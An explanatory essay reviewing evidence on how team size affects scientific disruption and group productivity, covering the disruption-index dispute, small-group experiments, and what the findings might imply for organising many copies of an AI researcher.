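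Unusual combinations of sources in a paper's reference list, a common measure of novelty, become slightly more frequent as teams grow to about ten authors. Beyond that size, their frequency falls sharply, to below the level for solo authors. Adding people may therefore help a team connect distant fields even as its papers become less disruptive.

However, this evidence about references is not independent of the disruption scores. In *Small Teams Think Deep*, Lingfei Wu, the lead researcher, compares a disruptive paper to an eclipse, in which a new idea blocks the view of those behind it. He says this led him to predict that small teams would cite older and less visible work, since a paper can more easily eclipse obscure references than famous ones. By the same reasoning, citing obscure work can raise a paper's DI even if its idea is not especially new, because *N*<sub>R</sub> and *N*<sub>B</sub>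 are small whenever few later papers cite the references. The pattern in the references may therefore be partly a cause of high scores and not only a sign of deeper thinking.

Small teams also wait longer for recognition. Wu and colleagues measured delayed attention with an index that is high when other scientists ignore a paper for years and then cite it heavily. The percentile rank of solo and two-person papers on this index was twice that of ten-person papers. Disruptive papers were less likely than developmental ones to be among the 1 percent most cited within 20 years, but more likely after 30. They were also more likely to be among the 10 percent least cited at almost every stage. A laboratory that judged projects by how quickly others took them up would tend to drop disruptive work.

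Large teams may later develop what small teams start. The researchers followed 2,640 highly cited small-team papers that gained recognition late, and found that a growing share of their citations came from teams of more than three people. This fits a division of labour, but large teams were becoming more common anyway. The share of articles by three or fewer authors fell from 91 percent in 1954 to 37 percent in 2014, so large teams would probably supply a growing share of citations to almost any old paper.

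Large teams may prefer to build on recent successes because they have more to lose. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, told The Conversation that small teams take more chances because they put less money and fewer careers at stake. If a two-year project fails, a pair of researchers loses four person-years of work, while a team of 50 loses 100. Wu and colleagues add that large teams need a steady stream of funding and success to pay their bills. Evans told Physics World that small teams also have more to gain from unusual directions, because they can't compete with large teams at extending existing work.

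Evans has another explanation that does not depend on money. He told The Conversation that large groups have to reach consensus, and that what many people can agree on is "yesterday's hits". Walsh also suggested that small teams may find it easier to change direction when something unexpected turns up, rather than starting with better ideas. The citation data cannot distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for AI. Walsh's point about careers would not apply to copies of an AI researcher, but a failed project with 500 copies would still waste more computing time than one with five. A need for consensus could make a group of copies cautious even if failure wasted nothing.

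### Unmeasured costs and missing failures

The data do not measure coordination costs. They do not record how many hours a team worked, how much of that time it spent in meetings, or how long the project took. In The Conversation, the organisational psychologist Steve Kozlowski attributes the advantage of small groups to the burden of coordinating large ones. That is plausible, but a perfectly coordinated team that chose a safe project would also get a low DI. The 2019 finding therefore does not confirm Brooks's law, though both seem to favour small teams.

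The data also leave out many failures. Unpublished projects have no score, and Wu and colleagues scored only papers with at least one citation, which excludes about a third of the articles in their database. Small teams that take more risks probably have more failures of this kind. The scores show what small teams achieve when they publish work that others cite, but not how many attempts that took, which a research manager would also need to know.

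### What the researchers recommended to funders

Wu and colleagues call both small and large teams essential and want science policy to support a range of team sizes. Some questions need a single huge collaboration, and the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* gives the Large Hadron Collider as an example. For other complex questions, the researchers think many independent small teams may do better than one consortium. Evans advises funders to act like venture capitalists, backing many small and "largely disconnected" efforts and expecting most of them to fail.

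Jason Owen-Smith, who helped devise the index but had no part in the study, also argued in The Scientist for a mix of large teams that strengthen existing ideas and small ones that take risks. The study does not show what the best mix would be, because it measures how disruptive papers are but not how much a field gains from one more disruptive paper compared with one more developmental one.

Funding more small teams may not be enough to produce more disruptive research. Wu and colleagues examined 477,702 papers that acknowledged funding from major government agencies in the United States, Europe, China, Germany and Japan. Small teams with this funding were as developmental as large ones. The researchers suggest that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, that applicants may write safe proposals because they expect this, or that a funded team may feel bound to follow the plan it submitted.

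Dividing a collective of AI researchers into teams of five may not be enough to keep it original, because the teams' independence may matter as much as their size. If small human teams lose their advantage when they answer to a cautious funder, small teams of AI copies might lose theirs when one laboratory approves all their projects by the same criteria.

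## Whether the small-team advantage is a measurement artefact

Neither side of this dispute denies that average DI falls as the number of authors rises, but they disagree about whether the fall has anything to do with originality. DI depends partly on a paper's reference list, so if large teams write longer lists, their scores could fall even if their ideas were just as new.

### Citation inflation

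The objection began as a reply to a widely reported study, which found that research had become less disruptive over the decades. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, argued that the index would have declined even if research had not become less disruptive. The number of papers published each year grows by about 3.3 percent and the average reference list by about 1.8 percent, so the total number of citations doubles every 13.6 years. They call this growth citation inflation. Papers in their data averaged 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s.

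To show the effect on DI, they rearrange its formula, in which *N*<sub>R</sub> is the number of later papers that cite only a work's references:

DI = [(*N*<sub>F</sub> − *N*<sub>B</sub>) / (*N*<sub>F</sub> + *N*<sub>B</sub>)] / [1 + *N*<sub>R</sub> / (*N*<sub>F</sub> + *N*<sub>B</sub>)].

The numerator always lies between −1 and +1, but the denominator has no upper limit, because *N*<sub>R</sub> tends to grow with the number of references and with their popularity. Even one famous reference can make the denominator large. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) compares two hypothetical papers that differ only in how often other people cite one of their references. One scores 0.69 with a citation rate typical of the 1980s, and the other scores 0.45 with a rate typical of the 2000s.

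They also simulated citation networks that contained no teams or discoveries. DI fell while reference lists kept growing, and rose once they held the length of the lists fixed.

Their best test on real papers uses PNAS Plus, a longer, online-only format that the journal PNAS introduced in 2011. The journal handled submissions in both formats the same way. Among 18,644 articles from 2011 to 2015, those in PNAS Plus averaged 57 references and the others 41, but the two groups had similar citation counts and team sizes. The PNAS Plus articles had scores slightly closer to zero, and the difference in references accounted for the whole gap.

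This test ignored the sign of the scores, so it shows that long lists pull scores towards zero, which would raise a negative score. This pull lowers a group's average only if that average is positive, so it cannot by itself give large teams the negative average that would make them look developmental.

Any comparison of team sizes should therefore allow for the length of the reference list. The 2023 analysis controlled for this, along with citations and publication year, in 3 million papers with up to ten authors. Going from 5 references to 50 lowered DI by about 0.06, while going from one author to ten raised it by about 0.01. The 2025 analysis covered 7.8 million papers and compared each score with the average for the same journal and year. DI again rose with team size, from about three authors upwards, but the difference between 2 authors and 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations. Petersen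 and colleagues call that inconsequential for deciding how to put a team together. Their results are better evidence that the effect of team size is small than that large teams are more disruptive.

### How long to wait for citations

In 2025, Lin and colleagues defended the 2019 finding by attributing the positive slope that Petersen and colleagues had found to their citation window, the number of years after publication in which citations are counted. Petersen and colleagues had used five years, whereas the 2019 study had used the longest period available for each paper. Small teams tend to wait longer for recognition, so a short window may miss much of the disruption they cause.

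Lin and colleagues refitted the 2023 regression to papers from six years, counting citations up to 2020. This gave papers from 2019 a window of one year and papers from 1995 a window of 25. They reproduced the positive slope at five years, but it turned negative at about ten years and stayed negative at 20 and 25. The papers with longer windows were also older, so the change might have come from their age. To check this, they scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 with both a five-year and a twenty-year window, and found almost the same reversal.

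This is a strong reply to the claim that large teams are slightly more disruptive, since the sign of that result depends on using a short citation window, which is hard to justify for slow-moving fields. But with a five-year window, disruption rises with team size only when researchers also control for references and citations. An early version of the 2019 study by Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell with team size whatever the window, and later work on papers from before 1990 found the same at every window from 2 to 30 years.

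Some evidence also goes against the slow-recognition explanation. If that explanation were right, longer windows should make the estimated effect of team size more negative. When Leibel and Bornmann compared many statistical models, longer windows made the effect slightly less negative on average, although their sample was much smaller and came mostly from biology and medicine.

### Running all the versions

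The two sides used different databases, citation windows, controls and rules for excluding unusual papers, so it was hard to tell which difference mattered. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to find out with a multiverse analysis, which repeats the analysis under every combination of the disputed choices.

They used five versions of DI, which differ in how many of a work's references a later paper must cite before it counts as building on them. The original index sets this threshold at one. Higher thresholds filter out citations that authors add as a courtesy. The researchers combined these versions with four citation windows and four yes-or-no choices: whether to control for citations, control for references, exclude extreme papers, and compare authors only with themselves. This gives 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 320 models.

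The disruption index (DI) is inaccurate when a database is missing some of a paper's references, so Leibel and Bornmann kept only papers whose references were all in the database. Of 8.6 million publications from 2000 to 2005, about 187,000 met this condition, and 108,322 remained after further exclusions.

| Models | Number | Significantly negative | Significantly positive | Average change in score per extra author |
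|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 320 | 222 | 38 | −0.0069 standard deviations |
| Judged equally plausible | 60 | 58 | 0 | −0.0091 standard deviations |

On the same papers, Wu and colleagues' method gave a negative estimate of the relationship between team size and disruption, and Petersen and colleagues' method gave a positive one, so differences in data alone do not explain their disagreement. Comparing each author's papers only with that author's other papers lowered the estimate by 0.0075 on average, while controlling for citations raised it by 0.0049. Controlling for references, which much of the dispute is about, raised it by only 0.0013. Replacing the original disruption index with its strictest version raised it by 0.0077.

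The 60 plausible models all compare papers by the same author, control for citations and use a window of at least ten years. The first condition is well justified, because particularly creative people may prefer small teams. Controlling for citations is harder to justify. Leibel and Bornmann warn against controlling for any variable through which team size has its effect, and citations might be one, since a larger team can publicise its work to more people. Dropping that control would probably make the estimates more negative, so this doubt doesn't support the critics of the 2019 finding.

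The effect is tiny either way. Going from two authors to seven, a range that covers over three-quarters of the papers, lowers the expected score by about 5 percent of a standard deviation, or 8 percent in the most negative of the 60 models. By comparison, the gap between the median author and authors at the 90th percentile of disruptiveness is 30 percent of a standard deviation. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that small and large teams contribute about equally to disruptive and developmental science.

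This estimate is close to the 2019 study's, although it sounds like a refutation. A standard deviation in their sample is about 0.013 on the DI scale, so their average estimate is a fall of roughly 0.00012 per extra author. Wu and colleagues found a fall of 0.00018 when they compared scientists with themselves. The two groups of researchers disagree mainly about whether an effect of this size is worth acting on.

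The multiverse analysis doesn't settle whether small teams write more of the rare, extremely disruptive papers, because all 320 models estimate changes in the average. The 2019 study found solo papers about six times as common as ten-author papers in the top 5 percent. But faulty records distort results most at that extreme, because a paper whose references are all missing from the database gets the maximum disruption score of +1 as soon as anyone cites it.

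### Why longer reference lists lower the score

In October 2026, Huang and Xie made the most ambitious challenge so far to the 2019 result. Using data on about 47 million papers, they argue that large teams are more disruptive and that the earlier result comes largely from reference lists. Within a given decade, each additional author is associated with 0.3 to 0.5 more references, depending on how they weight the data.

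Longer reference lists affect DI in two ways. The paper in the earlier example scores 0.1 because six later papers cite it without citing any of its references, four cite it along with at least one of them, and ten cite only the references. Suppose the paper had also cited a popular statistics manual. Two of the six papers cite the manual too, as do 78 others that cite neither the paper nor any of its other references. The two papers move from *N*<sub>F</sub> to *N*<sub>B</sub>, because they now cite the paper together with one of its references, and the 78 join *N*<sub>R</sub>. The score becomes (4 − 6)/98, or −0.02. The extra reference changes the paper's classification from mildly disruptive to mildly developmental, although its content and later influence are the same.

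In Huang and Xie's data, average DI falls steeply as reference lists grow, becomes negative at about 11 references, reaches its lowest point at about 30 and then levels off just below zero. The shift of citing papers from *N*<sub>F</sub> to *N*<sub>B</sub> explains why the average can become negative. The pull towards zero described by Petersen and colleagues could not explain this.

To test whether DI could fall without real differences in disruption, Huang and Xie shuffled the citations at random while keeping each paper's number of references and citations almost unchanged. DI still fell by 0.0141 between the shortest reference lists and its lowest point, compared with 0.0165 in the real network. The similarity is a little misleading, because shuffling removes nearly all cases in which a later paper cites both a work and its references, so the shuffled scores fall towards zero but never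 become negative. The test shows that the formula can produce a fall almost as large as the real one, but not that the real fall arises in the same way.

Another problem with the argument is that larger teams have not always cited more references. According to the supplement, solo papers from the 1970s averaged 20.6 references and papers with ten or more authors averaged 18.5. In the 1980s the figures were 24.7 and 22.3. Yet DI also fell with team size among papers from before 1990, so longer average lists cannot explain the pattern in that period. Differences in the spread of list lengths might. Huang and Xie find that solo papers are concentrated among the very short lists, which raise average DI a lot, while very long lists hardly lower it further. Data on the spread for each decade would settle the point, but they do not show it.

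Removing the influence of reference lists altogether might also be a mistake. Leibel and Bornmann give the example of Jorge Hirsch's 2005 paper on the *h*-index, a measure of a scientist's citations. The paper launched a new line of research and cited only six works. People with a radically new idea may have few predecessors to cite. If small teams have such ideas more often, their short reference lists partly reflect their originality, and adjusting for list length would hide some of what the disruption index is supposed to detect.

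### Equalising the lists

Huang and Xie next randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until every team size had the same distribution of reference counts as solo papers. They then recalculated DI on the altered network, and repeated the procedure 12 times. DI fell with team size at every citation window before the deletions, but rose at every window afterwards, from two years to no limit. This also weakens the citation-window reply, since the slope stays positive at 20 and 30 years.

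Deleting references raises DI, as Huang and Xie acknowledge, so they draw conclusions only from the direction of the slope. But they delete references only from papers with several authors, which could also affect the direction. Authors who cite just ten works probably choose the ones they relied on most. Cutting a list from 30 to ten at random is as likely to keep a passing mention as the essential predecessor. If the predecessor is deleted, later papers that cite both it and the team's paper count as citing the team's paper alone. A shortened list may therefore produce a higher score than a genuine list of the same length, and this would raise scores only for the larger teams.

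A fairer test would compare papers that actually cite the same number of works. Huang and Xie plot such a comparison and find that DI falls with reference count in much the same way for every team size, with only small differences between teams. They don't report a reversal there. This suggests that reference lists matter much more to DI than team size does, but it also means the claim that large teams are more disruptive depends heavily on the deletions and on a new measure.

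### The one-reference index

That measure, the one-reference disruption index (1D), compares a work with each of its references separately and then takes the average. For a work with a set *R* of references,

1D = (1/|*R*|) Σ<sub>*r* ∈ *R*</sub> (*N*<sub>F</sub><sup>(*r*)</sup> − *N*<sub>B</sub><sup>(*r*)</sup>) / (*N*<sub>F</sub><sup>(*r*)</sup> + *N*<sub>B</sub><sup>(*r*)</sup> + *N*<sub>R</sub><sup>(*r*)</sup>),

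where |*R*| is the number of references and the three counts now concern the single reference *r*. An extra reference adds one more term to the average, but does not enlarge the denominators of the others. To save computing time, Huang and Xie estimate the average from 30 random draws for each paper.

The two indices can have opposite signs for the same paper. For example, a paper might have ten citations and three references, A, B and C. Eight of the ten citing papers also cite A, which has 12 other citations. One of those eight also cites B, which nobody else cites. None of the ten cites C, which has ten citations from elsewhere. The scores for A, B and C are −6/22, 8/10 and 10/20, and their mean, 1D, is about 0.34. If no paper outside the ten cites more than one of the references, DI is (2 − 8)/32, or about −0.19. DI is negative because most researchers who cite the paper treat it as a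 continuation of A, but A's score counts for only a third of 1D.

The average 1D score rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. The rise appears in all four broad areas of science, in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s and at every citation window. Its size is less certain, because a note in the supplement gives it as 0.019 instead of 0.06. Even the smaller figure is about an eighth of a standard deviation of 1D, somewhat larger than the effects in the earlier disputes.

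Huang and Xie defend the new index by testing how well it picks out breakthroughs that experts have recognised. They measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen recognised paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Recognised papers | Number | AUC of DI | AUC of 1D |
|---|---|---|---|
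| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

DI does badly on some of the sets. A randomly chosen *Science* breakthrough has only a 26 percent chance of having a higher DI than an ordinary paper.

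### Impact or disruption

However, a paper can get a high 1D just by having many citations. If a work has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 50, the score for that pair is (950 − 50)/1,000 = 0.9 even when every paper that cites the reference also cites the work. If a work has ten citations and the reference has 500, the score is at most 10/510, or about 0.02, even when no paper cites both. Prize-winning papers usually have far more citations than most of their references, and ordinary papers often have fewer. An index like this would therefore separate the two groups fairly well even if it contained no information about disruption.

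Huang and Xie checked whether 1D merely reflects the number of references. It does not, since the number of references has an AUC between 0.31 and 0.65 on the six sets. But they did not run the same check on the number of citations, or compare recognised papers with ordinary papers that were equally cited. Without one of these tests, the high AUCs are weak evidence that 1D measures disruption. The comparison of teams has the same problem, because papers by large teams receive more citations, which alone might raise their 1D.

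Lin and colleagues made a similar case in a reply later the same month. A work's score relative to one of its references can be negative only if the reference has more than half as many citations as the work. Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones, and a well-known work scores close to +1 relative to the obscure ones. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with the 1995 paper on a Bose–Einstein condensate in sodium, which came a few months after another group succeeded with rubidium. Its score relative to the rubidium paper is −0.59, but its scores relative to older work on magnetic and optical traps are +0.89 and +0.96. Its DI is −0.55 and its 1D is +0.61.

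The sodium paper is one of many such cases. Of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers, 107 have a negative DI, and 106 of those have a positive 1D. Lin and colleagues also repeated the Nobel test using the absolute value of DI. The AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.97 for 1D. Nobel papers are unusually common at both ends of the DI scale, so an index does better on this test without distinguishing disrupting from developing, which is a good reason not to choose a measure of disruption by how well it detects prizes.

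The length of reference lists also affects 1D. Among papers with the same number of authors, Lin and colleagues find that 1D rises as lists get longer, presumably because the additional references are mostly obscure. Huang and Xie also report a rise over much of the range, though they suggest that longer lists may contain different kinds of relationships. Large teams now write longer lists, so list length may bias 1D in their favour, much as it biases DI against them.

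Huang and Xie define a second version of 1D that gives more weight to frequently cited references, which would address part of this criticism, but they report results only for the unweighted version. They do not seem to have responded to the reply as of early December 2026.

The reply also has weaknesses. Lin and colleagues say that DI has no consistent trend with reference-list length, which is hard to reconcile with the steep fall Huang and Xie found in the same database, or with the PNAS comparison. Their positive evidence for the 2019 finding comes from papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. At each length, papers by several authors are more likely than solo papers to be in the bottom 5 percent of DI, especially if they have ten or more authors. This supports the part of the finding that large teams develop science. Lin and colleagues do not report who writes the top 5 percent at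 equal list lengths, so this evidence does not show whether small teams disrupt science.

Even the half it supports, that large teams are overrepresented in the bottom 5 percent of DI scores, may partly reflect impact. A paper needs a large share of all the citations that go to it and its references to get a strongly negative DI, so only fairly well-cited papers can reach the bottom 5 percent. If large teams were also overrepresented at the top, the most likely explanation would be that more people cite their papers.

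Part of the dispute is about what disruption means. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference*, argue that DI in effect shows whether a paper has replaced its best-known predecessor, as light bulbs replaced candles. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) rewrites the index using the ratio of that predecessor's citations to the paper's own. On this view, a famous reference should count for more, and the average in 1D discards the most relevant information. Someone who sees disruption as a break with a whole body of work might prefer the average.

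But DI has problems even if we accept its defenders' interpretation. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that DI can give conflicting scores to papers that made the same discovery at the same time. Such papers can hardly differ much in how far they changed their field, so the difference in scores must come from something else, such as what each group happened to cite.

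One of Huang and Xie's arguments doesn't rely on an index. Nobel Prize-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same fields and decades. However, a few very large collaborations can greatly raise an average like this. In a set of about 470 papers, two with a thousand authors each would account for nearly the whole difference.

They do not claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive, since team size may be a proxy for equipment, money or the choice of topic. They studied only scientific papers, so their work does not challenge the 2019 results for patents and software, although both were already weaker than the result for papers.

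### Using the finding in arguments about AI collectives

The fall in average DI is weak evidence that a large collective of research copies will lack originality. The sign of the effect depends on disputed choices, and in the models with the best justification the effect is too small to matter much. The results for 1D are no better as evidence that a larger collective will be more original, until somebody separates disruption from citations. In a summary of an earlier review by Leibel and Bornmann, LMU Munich advises against basing science policy on studies of this kind until researchers better understand the index and its limits. A forecast about AI requires even more extrapolation. The multiverse analysis covered teams of up to 15 authors, so extending its estimate in a straight line to a thousand research copies would be meaningless.

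The 2019 finding that small teams cite older and less popular work still holds, because it does not depend on DI or any other measure of disruption. It is a difference in how groups search the literature. Experimenters could look for it directly by comparing what small and large groups of research copies read and cite.

Going from the median author to one at the 90th percentile makes about six times as much difference as going from a team of seven to a team of two. Part of the gap between authors may come from citation habits, but it suggests that, for an AI laboratory, the choice of model, or of the methods that different copies use, could matter more than whether copies work in pairs or groups of seven.

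Citation scores would also be a poor way to evaluate the copies' work. A model can attach a hundred references to a paper as easily as ten. The longer list would tend to push the paper's DI score towards zero and might raise its 1D score, although the discovery would be the same.

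## Why human groups lose output as they grow

Commit records and citation scores show what groups of different sizes produced, but they are poor evidence about causes because the researchers studying these groups didn't decide who joined them. Psychologists can assign people to groups and measure what each person adds. Their tasks are much simpler than research, but their experiments can separate lost motivation from poor coordination, which look the same in a record of output.

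### Pulling on a rope

Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, had people pull on a rope alone and in groups. On average, people in pairs pulled 93 percent as hard as they did alone, people in groups of three 85 percent, and people in groups of eight only 49 percent. A group of eight therefore pulled with about the combined force of four people pulling separately.

A straight line through these figures falls by about seven percentage points for each person added. It has the same formula as the toy model of communication links in software teams, with *c* at 0.07. If the line continued, total pull would peak at about eight people and reach zero by 16. Sixteen people pulling a rope would exert some force, so the decline must level off somewhere.

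Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, tried to find out where groups lose output. They knew Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiment only from a brief summary published in 1927, so they designed their own, with footrests to prevent slipping and an electronic gauge to measure the pull. They tested 102 male students in 17 groups of six. Pairs pulled at 91 percent of their solo strength, threes at 82 percent and sixes at 78 percent. The differences between groups of three, four, five and six were small enough to be due to chance.

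Their second experiment removed the need to coordinate. Each of 36 students stood blindfolded at the front of the rope, believing that up to five others were pulling behind him. The others were the experimenters' assistants, who swayed the rope slightly and made sounds of exertion but did not pull. No student became suspicious. The students pulled at 85 percent of their solo strength when they thought they were in a group of three, and at 86 percent in a supposed group of six. Because no one else was pulling, poor coordination could not have caused the drop, so they must have been trying less hard.

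In groups of six, the real groups lost 22 percentage points and the sham groups lost 14. This suggests that lost motivation caused almost two-thirds of the decline and poor coordination the rest. The split is rough because the two experiments used different measuring equipment and only the second used blindfolds. Ingham and colleagues suggest that people felt less responsible in a group, or took advantage of a gauge that could not show who was slacking.

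For very large groups, how the loss per person changes with group size matters more than what causes it. The students' effort fell when they thought they had one or two co-workers, but it did not keep falling as the supposed group grew. If a million workers each lost 14 percent of their effort, they would still do the work of 860,000, and adding more workers would still help. Adding workers stops helping only if the loss per person keeps growing with the group. The loss from lower motivation did not keep growing in groups of up to six, though these experiments don't rule out that it does in larger groups.

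### Team size on a realistic task

People pulling a rope together can only add their strength. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) examined work in which people could also help each other. In 2012, volunteers read tweets about a typhoon in the Philippines and mapped the damage for a United Nations agency. The researchers recreated this job with 1,567 of the same tweets and randomly assigned 258 online workers to 47 teams of 1 to 32 people. Each team had an hour. Members could see and correct each other's reports and talk in chat rooms, but nobody told them how to organise themselves.

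People in the largest teams put in about 30 percent less effort than people working alone. They also switched to easier work, spending about half as much of their time classifying damage and about 1.5 times as much dismissing irrelevant tweets. They had fairly strong incentives to work, because their pay depended on both how long they were active and the team's results, and they knew the researchers were monitoring them.

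However, some of this apparent loafing may have been coordination. Mao and colleagues calculated each person's effort by multiplying the number of actions of each kind by the average time that kind took. They did not count reading a colleague's report as an action, so a conscientious worker who spent ten minutes catching up with what 31 other people had done would look lazy. Research copies might not slack off, but they would still have to read each other's reports.

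Even with 30 percent less effort from each person, a team of 32 supplies about as much effort as 22 people working alone. Larger teams produced better maps, all the way up to 32 people, although many members of large teams complained that there were too many people to coordinate. Output per person seemed to fall as teams grew, but the bend in the performance curve was not statistically significant. Some bend would appear even if everyone worked equally hard, because teams find the easy events first and there were only 49 known events.

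Mao and colleagues also tested whether large teams did better than the same number of people working separately. They pooled the reports of people who had worked alone and scored the result from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding real events and lower scores for false reports. Small pools beat small teams, but the pools' scores peaked at about eight hours of combined work and then declined, because each new person added errors along with correct reports. Teams of 16 or more averaged 0.535, compared with 0.348 for pools of that size.

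The pools were at a disadvantage because nobody removed the errors from their combined reports. One editor working for an hour might have closed much of the gap. The result is good evidence that somebody has to check and merge the work of a large group, but weaker evidence that all the members need to collaborate. The result also rests on only eight large teams. A laboratory could run copies of an AI researcher independently and have a few of them check the work, which would need far fewer communication links than a single team.

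### When working together pays

How much a group gains or loses depends heavily on its task. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a puzzle in which people assign students to rooms. Each student values some rooms more than others, and the solution must obey rules such as keeping two students apart. One easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers randomly assigned 828 people to work alone or in groups of three, and gave everyone puzzles at five levels of difficulty.

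Overall, the groups' solutions were better than those of a randomly chosen individual, but slightly worse than those of the person with the best earlier scores out of three working alone. On the hardest puzzle, groups were about as fast as the fastest individuals and earned more points per minute than any of the individuals chosen for comparison. But three people use three times as much labour per minute as one, so the groups' output per person was still much lower.

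The timing of each move shows that groups found a first solution sooner than individuals and, on hard puzzles, also reached their best solution sooner. They then spent longer trying alternatives that were no better and agreeing to stop. Groups looked better on hard puzzles because the time they saved grew with difficulty, while the time they lost stayed roughly the same.

About 14 percent of the time, groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6 percent for the highest-scoring individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest saving the best solution automatically and giving a leader the power to end the discussion. Both would be easy to arrange for software agents, at least when a program can calculate the score.

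*Better together* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, found a different pattern. In it, 85 people worked alone or in groups of three over video calls. Individuals scored 0.94 on both easy and hard puzzles, while groups scored 1.00 on the easy ones and 0.90 on the hard ones. The difference on hard puzzles narrowly missed statistical significance. Even the difference on easy puzzles is shaky, because the analysis treats 42 group members as separate observations although they formed only 14 groups, each of which submitted joint answers. The hard puzzles had only eight students and six rooms, so the experiment did not test whether groups do better on much harder problems.

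*The Task Space* shows more clearly how much the results depend on the task. In its experiment, 1,231 people did 20 tasks, at three levels of difficulty, alone or in groups of three or six. Groups beat a randomly chosen person working alone in 93 percent of the conditions, but beat the best of an equal number of people working alone in only 26 percent. Harder versions of the room puzzle favoured groups, as in the 2021 experiment, but harder versions of a Whac-a-Mole game favoured individuals.

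Groups did best on tasks whose answers were easy to verify. If one person unscrambles an anagram, everyone else can see that the word is right. Groups did worse when people could not tell whether a solution would work, as in a moral dilemma. A collective of AI researchers can check whether a change to the training code makes a run faster, but it may have no quick way to tell which of five research directions will matter in two years. Adding members may therefore help much more with the code than with the choice of direction.

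Groups also did better on creative tasks, but only compared with one person. Asked for ways to categorise foods, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Three equally good people who never repeated each other would have produced three times as many, and six people six times as many. Older studies found that people who brainstorm together produce fewer distinct ideas than the same number working separately. For a laboratory with plenty of copies, the more useful comparison is with copies working separately, since it could run them that way instead.

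### Hierarchy, distance and crowded fields

Evidence about real research, which lasts longer than an hour and requires expertise, again comes from self-selected teams. One possible reason large teams lose originality is that they leave the thinking to a few members. *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) used 89,575 statements in which authors listed who did what. It classed authors as leaders if they conceived, designed, led, supervised, coordinated, interpreted or wrote up the research. A team is flat if most of its authors were leaders and tall if few were. The researchers then trained a model to estimate the share of leaders in 16.4 million other papers.

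Larger teams tended to be taller, meaning more hierarchical. Flat teams combined more unusual topics, and their papers had higher disruption scores and more citations after 20 years, whereas tall teams had more citations in the first ten years. These patterns also held among papers by the same person, with team size controlled for. Hierarchy may suit lead authors better than supporting authors, since lead authors published more in tall teams and supporting authors published more in flat ones.

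Xu and colleagues leave open whether hierarchy causes the differences, since routine projects may simply suit tall teams. The measure is also less reliable than the sample size suggests, because the model infers people's roles partly from their careers. Its estimates of the share of leaders correlate at only 0.66 with the authors' own statements.

The statements are hard to interpret consistently. Xu and colleagues report that leaders make up 43 percent of authors on average in the journal PLOS ONE and 45 percent in PNAS. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Large*, apply the same definition to papers from PNAS and seven PLOS journals, but find that leaders make up more than 75 percent of the authors in half of the papers from outside China, Japan and South Korea. Measuring hierarchy by the authors' career ages can even reverse its relationship with team size. *Team Power Dynamics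 and Team Impact* (2021) uses that measure and finds that larger teams in computer science are less hierarchical.

A large team does not have to be hierarchical. Liu and colleagues classify 45 percent of Chinese papers as the work of tall (hierarchical) teams, compared with 20 percent of American ones, and a gap remains between teams of the same size. They link the gap to national culture and to how agencies fund research. A laboratory that runs copies of an AI researcher could also choose how many of them propose ideas. Whether a flat structure helped would depend on whether the extra copies proposed different ideas.

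Another possible cause is that people who work far apart find it hard to develop an idea together. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) examined 20 million papers and 4 million patents. The share of papers with a disruption score above zero fell from 28 percent for teams in one city to 22 percent for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, it fell from 67 to 55 percent. With controls for field, period, team size, individual authors and several other differences, the share fell only from 20.4 to 19.5 percent for papers and from 58.2 to 56.5 percent for patents. Most of the original gap therefore came from other differences between the teams.

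Their evidence about who did which tasks is more informative. When the same scientists moved from a local to a remote team, the share who helped conceive the research fell from 63 to 51 percent, while the share who performed experiments hardly changed. In remote teams, but not in local ones, two authors were less likely to conceive the research together when one was cited far more than the other. The rate in remote teams fell from 33 percent for authors with similar citation records to 23 percent when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other.

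Lin and colleagues attribute this to tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Two people in one room can work on a half-formed idea with gestures and quick questions, but a distant colleague is more useful once the plan is written. The explanation is plausible, though a scientist may also seek out a distant specialist because the plan is finished and needs one more measurement. If tacit knowledge is the cause, copies of an AI researcher could avoid much of the problem by passing on their complete working state, at least until each had worked for days on its own part of a project and had too much to pass on.

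Small teams may also suffer from crowding if there are too many of them. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Chu and Evans used 90 million papers to study how fields change as they publish more each year. An immunologist's essay, *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, summarises their argument that in large fields it is harder for new papers to gain attention, established ideas become harder to challenge, and progress does not keep up with the number of papers.

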